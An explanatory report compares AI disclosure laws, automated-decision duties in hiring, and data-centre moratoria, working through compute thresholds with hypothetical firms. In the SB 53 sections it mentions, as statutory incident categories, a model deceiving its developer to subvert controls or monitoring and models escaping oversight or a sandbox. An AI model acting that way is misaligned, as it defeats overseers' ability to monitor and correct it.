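# Policy instruments for governing advanced AI: disclosure, civil-rights duties and development moratoria

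## What the three instruments are and what each one regulates

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence mainly through three kinds of law. Disclosure laws require the few companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage risks and to report serious incidents to the government. Civil-rights and consumer duties apply to organisations, such as employers and lenders, that use software to make decisions about people. They give those people a right to know that the software is being used and to ask for a human review. Moratoria temporarily stop an activity. Most of those adopted so far stop data-centre construction, though some proposals would also halt the training of AI models.

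Disclosure laws regulate information that a handful of developers hold, civil-rights duties regulate decisions about individuals, and development moratoria regulate the physical capacity to build and run AI. A legislature can therefore pass any one of them without addressing the problems that the other two are meant to solve.

The models at issue are general-purpose models, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines by their ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of such models. They did so mostly by choice, and the same report notes that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal duties. California enacted its disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower one on 14 May 2026, according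 to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). New York's governor ordered the first statewide data-centre moratorium two months later.

### One model, one employer, one data centre

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Larkfield, a Californian company with revenue of $2 billion a year, trains a large language model. Dunmore Foods, a supermarket chain in Colorado, pays to use the model to score job applicants. Larkfield wants a new 100-megawatt data centre in upstate New York to serve Dunmore and its other customers. Legally, Larkfield is the developer because it built the system, and Dunmore is the deployer because it uses the system on people.

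Whether the law covers Larkfield depends largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training uses these operations to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a very large body of examples. American laws usually call a general-purpose model a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 operations.

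Suppose Larkfield trains a model on 60,000 specialised chips, each of which manages 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Together the chips perform 3 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold of 10^26 after about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days. If the run lasts 116 days, it uses 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. This total measures the computation used in training and is only loosely related to what the model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the value.

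Moratoria on data centres set their thresholds in megawatts instead. A megawatt, or 1,000 kilowatts, is a rate of electricity use. New York's threshold is 50 megawatts of continuous supply, typically for a building of at least 150,000 square feet, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First-in-Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Larkfield's 100-megawatt site, running at full load all year, would use 876,000 megawatt-hours, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes.

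Megawatts and training compute are related. If each chip draws 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 60,000 chips need 96 megawatts, so a site of the size Larkfield wants could complete the whole training run in under four months. But a megawatt threshold measures a site's capacity rather than the compute a developer has used to train a particular model, so a data centre that only answers customers' queries still counts in full towards it.

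### Disclosure: what developers know

Disclosure laws address catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

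Advocates of disclosure argue that outsiders cannot judge a danger of that size unless they know about it. Larkfield's tests might show that its model gives real help to someone trying to grow a pathogen, and without a legal duty to disclose the result, the company could keep it secret. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, and argued that published information, whistleblower protections and incident reports would let the public and future legislators make better decisions.

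Larkfield is a large frontier developer under California law because it has more than $500 million in revenue and a model over the compute threshold. It must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, as the statute defines them. Larkfield must also follow its own framework. The law does not set a level of safety that every model must reach or require a permit to release one, so a developer with modest precautions may well comply if it describes them honestly and follows them.

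Dunmore's applicants get almost nothing from this. An unfair rejection is far less serious than a catastrophic incident, and the closest Larkfield's report comes to the subject is a line on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The data centre's neighbours get nothing. The research behind these laws has the same limits. Bommasani and colleagues expressly set aside labour and the environmental effects of data centres, and Bengio and colleagues left bias and environmental impacts out of their 2026 edition after covering both the year before.

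### Civil-rights and consumer duties: what happens to one person

Dunmore receives 4,000 applications for 100 jobs. The model scores each applicant, and Dunmore's recruiters read only the 400 highest-scoring applications. Dunmore rejects the other 3,600 applicants on the score alone, regardless of any role its hiring policy gives to human judgement.

One risk here is discrimination. If Dunmore instructs the model to prefer men, that is intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment. More often the discrimination is unintentional. For example, if the model marks down gaps in employment, fewer women reach the top 400, because women more often leave work to raise children. This is disparate impact, in which a neutral rule or tool disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The other risk is deception, or at least concealment, since applicants may suppose that a person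 has read what they wrote.

Laws of this type cover automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, which is software whose output makes or materially influences a decision about a person. They apply to consequential decisions, meaning those about jobs, credit, housing, insurance, education, health care or something of similar weight. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, requires Dunmore to tell applicants that it uses such a tool, explain the tool's role to those it rejects, and offer them human review where commercially reasonable.

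These duties do not depend on training compute. A scoring model trained on a laptop is subject to the same duties as Larkfield's if it influences the same sort of decision. If Dunmore used the model only to summarise applications for a recruiter, with no score, ranking or recommendation, the new duties would not apply, but ordinary discrimination law would still cover the hiring.

Larkfield's duties depend on what it sold. If it marketed a hiring product, Colorado requires it to give Dunmore documentation on the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data behind it. If it sold a general assistant that was neither marketed nor contracted for hiring decisions, and Dunmore used it to rank applicants anyway, the duties rest with Dunmore. So a developer can be the main target of a disclosure law but have no duties under a civil-rights law for the same model.

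These duties also apply to one decision at a time, which is a real weakness against disparate impact. A rejected applicant can learn that software scored her and can correct an error in her record, but she cannot tell from her own notice that the tool rejected women at twice the rate of men. Someone has to compare outcomes across the whole pool to find that, and a right to an individual explanation does not provide the comparison. Dunmore's duties do not address whether the model could help to build a weapon, or who pays for the electricity.

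### Moratoria: how much AI anyone can build

A moratorium is a legal pause on an activity, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. Local governments have long used them in land-use disputes. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes the usual form as a "time out" in which a council stops approving plans or sites, or a utility stops granting water or sewer service, while officials decide on permanent rules. Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day moratorium in December 2026, citing utility costs, environmental impacts and grid reliability.

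Moratoria address more varied harms than the other two instruments, and many of those harms are local. Large data centres need a great deal of power and often water for cooling, and meeting that demand can harm people who never use the product. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports on a Cornell University study, published in *Nature Energy*, of four major American power grids between 2020 and 2025. The study found that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices most on grids that were already stretched, and that lower-income rural households bore the greatest burden in 2025.

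Other supporters worry that AI may improve, and displace workers, faster than governments can respond. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a national freeze on data center construction, partly for this reason. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the freeze as a pause in the development of AI itself.

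Which projects a pause should cover depends on which of these harms the drafter wants to prevent. If Larkfield paid for its own power plant and recycled its cooling water, it would address most of the complaints about bills and wells, but its new site would still add the same amount of computing capacity. A pause could reasonably exempt that project if its purpose were to protect ratepayers, but not if its purpose were to slow AI down.

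In New York, Larkfield's project would probably have to wait. The governor's order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more until another agency has studied their effects. Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) notes that facilities that already have all their permits are exempt. So if Larkfield had obtained all its permits in the spring, it could continue building.

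Even when the pause covers the new site, it doesn't restrict the trained model. Larkfield can keep selling access from existing data centres, or build in a state without a moratorium, and Dunmore can keep scoring applicants. Construction limits affect future capacity, after a delay, and a single state's limits mainly affect where that capacity is built. A pause on training would apply directly to Larkfield's next model, but enforcing it would require some way to find out who is training what.

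### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Most of these rules are statutes, which a legislature passes and a governor or president signs. An executive order is quicker because the head of the government directs agencies to use powers that existing law already gives them. New York has tried both. Governor Kathy Hochul signed her 50-megawatt order in July 2026, shortly after the legislature had passed a bill with a 20-megawatt threshold. The bill would cover a 30-megawatt data centre, which the order exempts. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported that she had until the end of the year to sign the bill, veto it or ask for amendments. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reported that it had not yet reached her desk on 3 December.

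The faster route has a narrower reach. Hochul also wants to change the tax incentives for very large data centres, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that she plans to go to the legislature for that in its 2027 session.

Enforcement usually falls to the state attorney general, who sues on the state's behalf. The usual sanction is a civil penalty, a payment that a court can order without a criminal conviction. In California, the penalty can reach $1 million per violation of the disclosure duties, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A private right of action lets the injured person sue as well. California gives this right to safety staff who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger at a frontier developer. Colorado's new act creates no such right, so an applicant whom Dunmore never notified can only complain to the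 attorney general, though she keeps any claims she has under older discrimination law.

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces a state law, or a state law displaces a local one. A federal law that sets a floor leaves stricter state laws in force, while one that sets a ceiling displaces them.

### Four questions for anyone drafting one of these laws

A law can define whom it covers by computing operations, revenue, megawatts or types of decision. Each is a proxy for what legislators care about, and companies can arrange their affairs to avoid being covered.

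What should it require? A duty to publish costs a developer far less than a duty to stop, and it also prevents less.

Larkfield writes its own framework and runs its own tests, and Dunmore holds the only full record of whom its tool turned away. Unless someone else can examine the framework, the tests and the record, the attorney general will depend heavily on whistleblowers, complaints and press reports.

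Finally, the instruments differ in what ends or changes them. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered. New York's order lasts until the state completes its study. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline, although the governor speaks of about a year. The moratorium in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would be much harder to end, because Congress would have to pass further laws on AI safety, workers and data centres that expressly state the moratorium is over.

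## Deciding which developers a disclosure law covers

Every American frontier law clearly covers Larkfield, whose model used three times the threshold amount of compute and which earns $2 billion a year. The laws' exact wording matters for borderline developers, such as a start-up with rich investors and few customers, or a firm that never releases its best model.

Legislators have used or considered five measures for deciding which developers to cover: the compute that went into a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI, the model's tested capabilities, and its number of users. Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging each one by how early a developer can know the result, how easy it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it.

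A threshold based on training compute can be applied before a training run begins, because the developer has to budget for the compute in advance. The data centre's operator may also be able to confirm the figure. However, compute predicts danger only loosely. Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts and shows whether the company can afford to comply, but it gives no information about the model. Spending on AI development tracks the scale of the work better than revenue does, but accountants have to decide how to divide the cost of chips that both train models and serve customers.

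Capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about. If they fear cyberattacks, they can cover developers whose models can find software vulnerabilities. But capability can be measured only after training, too late for duties that should apply during it, and experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust. User numbers are known even later. A threshold based on them suits harms that grow with adoption, but is little help against weapons, because a single user can be enough to cause harm.

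Outside checks on whether a law covers a company are important. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to "widespread null compliance".

### The tests in current laws and bills

*California SB 53* (2025) bases developers' duties on both compute and revenue. A company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model but does not exceed $500 million in revenue is still a frontier developer. It has some basic duties, including publishing a short report on each new model, but does not need a safety framework.

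New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that applied to developers spending at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced that test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Illinois used the same two numbers in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on 1 January 2027.

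The European Union's rules classify the model regardless of the company's size. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the systemic-risk category. The provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* such as benchmark results or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, that helps determine which models count as general-purpose.

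Representative Jay Obernolte's federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), adds development spending as a criterion and has three tiers. A developer needs only a frontier model to fall into the lowest tier.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Company test for heavier duties | Other limits or routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26, including fine-tuning | More than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | None in the definitions |
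| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | None in the definitions |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 in total creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | Commission can designate other models |
| FRONTIER bill, large developer | More than 10^26, including fine-tuning | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Must operate in interstate or foreign commerce |
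| FRONTIER bill, very large developer | Same | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Same |

The Illinois row follows the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act. The federal figures are three-year totals, so $50 million averages about $17 million a year. That is far below the states' $500 million, and the spending test mostly determines which developers are covered.

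### Estimating training compute

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, and the European Commission (2025) has an annex on both in its guidelines. The calculation for Larkfield's 60,000 chips used the hardware method. The architecture method works from the design of the model and the amount of data. For most language models it comes down to a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

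Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on, often a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those models the formula uses the number of active parameters, not the total.

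Suppose Tarn, a start-up that competes with Larkfield, trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

Tarn's original training run is 4% below the American threshold. Tarn then uses another 10% as much computation on fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. This brings the total to 1.056 × 10^26 operations. All three state laws and the FRONTIER bill add this later training to the original run, so Tarn becomes a frontier developer. If a statute counted only the original run, it would not cover Tarn, and other developers could avoid coverage by moving work from the original run to later training.

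The extra training makes no difference in Europe, because Tarn passed the 10^25 threshold about a tenth of the way through the original run. It may have had to notify the Commission before training ended. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that this duty can apply as soon as a provider can reasonably foresee crossing that threshold. California's law also applies early, since its definition includes anyone who has begun training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to meet its threshold.

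The rule of thumb is not accurate to within 4%, so an attorney general would need Tarn's training logs to prove that it had exceeded the threshold. Outsiders could not make even the rough estimate unless Tarn published both the parameter count and the token count.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Better training methods, data and model designs let developers get the same capability from less computation. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start takes 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If it falls sixfold a year, the same capability takes 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, well below even the EU's threshold. A developer could then match the models that first worried legislators without having any duties under an American frontier law.

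Threefold is close to a widely used estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. At those rates, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^25 in two years. They measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for a dangerous skill such as hacking may have fallen faster or slower, and their data stop in 2023. Sixfold is slightly beyond the fast end of their interval, so it is best used as a stress test.

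Another problem, according to Bommasani and colleagues, is that developers are shifting computation from training to answering questions. Using more computation for each answer can improve results without increasing training compute.

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many companies. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more companies will pass 10^26, including some well behind the leaders. A legislature that wants to cover every model that could help with a weapon has to lower the threshold as methods improve, while one that wants to cover only the few leading developers has to raise it. In their findings, California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and need another law.

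### Hard cases

**Well-funded firms with little revenue.** Suppose Tarn has raised $6 billion from investors, spent $3 billion of it on AI development in three years, and earned $80 million in that time. In California, New York and Illinois, it has the basic duties of a frontier developer but needs no safety framework, even though its model may be as capable as Larkfield's. Under the FRONTIER bill, it would be a large developer and would need a framework. If Tarn had earned only $40 million, it would not qualify as a large developer however much it spent, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. A test based only on spending would close that gap.

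Revenue tests also lag behind a company's growth. If a company's 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March of that year, the heavier state duties don't apply to it until January 2028. Under the FRONTIER bill, by contrast, the test is recalculated on the first day of each month.

Counting affiliates, meaning companies under common control, stops Larkfield from escaping the law by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. California's definition includes both direct and indirect control. The FRONTIER bill's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", which on a literal reading leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting error worth fixing before anyone relies on the definition.

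**Models used only inside the company.** The three state laws define a frontier developer by what it trains, whether or not it releases the result. If Larkfield reserves a model for its own engineers, the law still applies and Larkfield's framework must address internal use, but the company need not publish a report on that model until it gives a third party access. The FRONTIER bill counts a foundation model only if someone makes it available or uses it "in interstate or foreign commerce", and it is unclear whether that includes a model that never leaves a research team.

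New York's statute covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state, which would include a model confined to an office in Manhattan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the statute as applying to developers who make their models available in the state, so it may reach further than readers of that summary expect. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, by contrast, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

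Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability with relatively little computation. If a third company had Tarn's model write 10 trillion tokens and trained a 20-billion-parameter model on them, the training would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about 1% of the American threshold. Writing the text would take roughly another 8 × 10^24, at two operations per active parameter for each token. The total, 9.2 × 10^24, is still below the EU's threshold. It would exceed 10^26 only if a regulator also counted Tarn's own training run.

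The American texts do not specify whether a distilled model's compute total includes the larger model's compute. They count further training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", and the distilled model is arguably a new one. A frontier developer that distils its own model remains a frontier developer, but it does not have to report on a distilled model below the threshold.

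**Open-weight models that others modify.** Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. If Larkfield releases its 3 × 10^26 model this way, a small firm could remove the safety training with perhaps 10^22 operations. The modified model would have taken far more than 10^26 operations in total, but Larkfield would have used nearly all of them. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so the most natural reading is that neither law covers the small firm. Illinois's engrossed bill and the FRONTIER bill lack that wording, so whether they would cover the firm is more open to argument. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's act.

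Under the EU's numerical rule, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Larkfield's model, a third is 10^26. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the rule is hard to apply when nobody knows the original training compute, and that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. Under either approach, then, the last realistic point for assessing the danger is before Larkfield releases the weights. The FRONTIER bill lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

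None of the American definitions exempts a company because its headquarters are abroad. New York requires only that the model be at least partly in the state, so a foreign company that posts its weights online could come under the act as soon as someone in the state runs them. These laws are harder to enforce abroad, because a company with no American office or customers has little to lose from a civil penalty, and American officials cannot easily inspect a training run in another country. Some foreign models are also cheap enough to train that their developers can honestly report staying under 10^26 operations.

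### Regulating the company or the model

Many of these problems arise because the tests are based on a single training run. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argued for basing them on the company instead, using a measure such as its spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk depends on decisions a company makes across all its models, such as how to guard their weights, what staff may do with unreleased versions, and when a worrying test result should delay a launch. A law that covered Larkfield as a company could apply to its internal and distilled models without anyone having to count the operations used to train each one.

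Bommasani and colleagues are wary of tests based on general features of a company, such as its size or revenue. A size test could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer that built highly influential models, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. An established company in another industry could exceed a revenue limit while only experimenting with AI. The researchers also oppose using compute alone, and would treat it at most as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look.

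Measuring spending on AI instead of total revenue would mostly answer the objection about established companies. The DeepSeek objection is harder to answer, because a small team with an efficient method can stay under both a spending threshold and a compute threshold. Only a test of what the model can do will identify such a team, which is the argument for a power like the EU's to designate individual models.

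A sensible design would use training compute to identify developers at low cost and AI spending to decide which of them have heavier duties. It would apply those duties to all of a developer's highly capable models, regardless of how much compute each took to train. The FRONTIER bill partly follows this design. It uses spending for its upper tiers, but a developer still needs at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations to enter any of them, and the developer's framework has to cover only the models above that threshold.

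### Changing the thresholds later

Only the California legislature can change the law's numerical thresholds. In its yearly recommendations, the state's technology department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version dropped this power.

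New York gave a new office in its financial services department general authority to write rules, and from 2028 the office can recommend amendments in an annual report. The act mentions extra reporting duties as a subject for those rules but not thresholds, so replacing the 10^26 threshold by rule would risk a lawsuit. Illinois's engrossed bill provides for recommendations from 2029 but does not authorize rules on coverage. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can amend its 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

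The FRONTIER bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill's criteria for setting them include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold if the aim is to cover models that pose catastrophic risk. Even if the Under Secretary found that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the bill would give no authority to include them. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from adding their own disclosure duties on catastrophic risk, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains.

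The one-way power protects developers from an agency that keeps widening its own reach. A legislature could provide much the same protection by letting the official move the compute threshold up or down within fixed limits, such as 10^25 and 10^27, with the same 180 days' notice.

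## Writing the duties to publish, report and protect whistleblowers

A statute that covers Larkfield has to specify what the company must disclose, to whom and how soon. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the natural starting point because New York and Illinois both followed California's model. It requires covered companies to publish some information on their websites and to send other information confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

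### What Larkfield must publish

Larkfield must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. Four concern the risk itself: how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model may have crossed one, how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that a model used in-house gets around oversight. The other six are outside standards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

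The statute requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It does not require independent assessments, although Brookings says in its summary of the law that frameworks must include them. Larkfield could cover the topic by writing that it brings in outside evaluators when its managers think this would be useful.

Suppose Larkfield's framework includes this commitment: "If a model helps a novice with dangerous biology significantly more than a search engine does, our safety panel must approve extra safeguards before release." Researchers can compare that promise with other developers' promises, and a customer such as Dunmore can write it into a contract. If Larkfield releases such a model without that approval, the attorney general can sue. So the statute makes the promise legally binding, although Larkfield chose what to promise.

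Larkfield must publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil its framework. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model. Readers can check whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised in its framework, though a summary rarely gives enough detail to judge how good the tests were.

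The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Without this rule, a company could meet the publication duties with reassuring claims that its own tests contradicted.

Larkfield may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

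### What Larkfield must tell the state

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it. Large developers must therefore send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The statute lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. This seems an odd gap if the summaries are supposed to give early warning.

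All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
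- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm.

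Members of the public can report incidents through the same Cal OES portal as developers. The office must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. The statute exempts developers' reports from California's public records law, so journalists and rival companies cannot obtain them. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES will send the legislature and governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

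Cal OES can use a report to alert other agencies. It has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

### Who can blow the whistle

The public is unlikely to know about an incident inside a company, so if the developer fails to recognise or report one, the law relies largely on employees to reveal it. LawAI distinguishes two levels of whistleblower protection.

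California's general whistleblower statute already protects any Larkfield employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities. SB 53 makes that protection far more useful, because skipping a test promised in the framework, or failing to report an incident, is now a violation. A narrower group, the "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk even when no one has broken a law. A court may have to decide whether this group includes most information-security staff or only part of the safety team.

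Suppose three people at Larkfield believe that its new model could carry out a major cyberattack without human direction, and that Larkfield has broken no rule. The head of safety testing can tell the attorney general. A product engineer probably can't rely on the new protection, and a contractor hired to try to make the model misbehave can't either, because the law protects only employees. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors for such testing.

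Covered employees can take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also let them report anonymously, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Tech Policy Press still expects long and expensive litigation, partly because the statute is unclear about remedies.

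Employees with the extra protection may report a danger before anyone suffers harm. The definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires injury or death, determines who those employees are. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the problem when it reported in December 2025 that the law generally protects staff only once harm has occurred. It was more accurate in saying that employees must predict a great deal under the law. A tester may know that a safeguard has failed but be unable to estimate whether the result would be 5 deaths or 500.

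Early drafts also protected contractors, advisers and board members. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that AI companies feared for their trade secrets, and that more people might use the protection unfairly if too many had it. These concerns do not really explain the exclusion of contractors who do safety work. They often know as much as employees in the same role, and protecting reports made only to the attorney general would not make trade secrets public.

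### What California dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a way to shut a model down. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, says the bill would also have required testing and set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The firm also says the bill imposed strict liability (liability without fault), but the version that reached Newsom required developers to take reasonable care.

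The largest change is the loss of that duty of care. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether Larkfield's precautions were adequate, but under SB 53 it can ask only whether Larkfield described them, told the truth about them and followed them.

SB 53 lost more provisions while the legislature was considering it. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee's analysis still described annual third-party audits, which would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer required audits, and it required reporting stolen model weights only if someone was hurt.

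The sponsors accepted this mainly because Newsom had already shown that he would veto a stronger bill. He wrote in his veto message that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor to write a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". Newsom had also commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and in July 2025 Wiener's office presented the expanded bill as an application of the report's "trust, but verify" approach. The final law requires less verification than the experts recommended.

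Wiener now says that his critics were wrong to call the risks science fiction. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. That is a guess, and companies might have spent much of those two years fighting the law in court.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act nearly became a copy of California's SB 53. Governor Hochul proposed SB 53's language, which gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required no report until one had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders negotiated a 72-hour deadline and a broader trigger, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The amendments she signed in March 2026 kept both, so developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

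The event that triggers the reporting deadline matters more than the number of hours allowed. In California, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its lawyers finished investigating, while in New York an engineer's strong evidence can be enough to trigger the deadline.

New York's requirements for the framework and transparency report are almost the same as California's, but the rules for internal-use summaries differ slightly. In New York, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, while in California it can choose any reasonable schedule itself.

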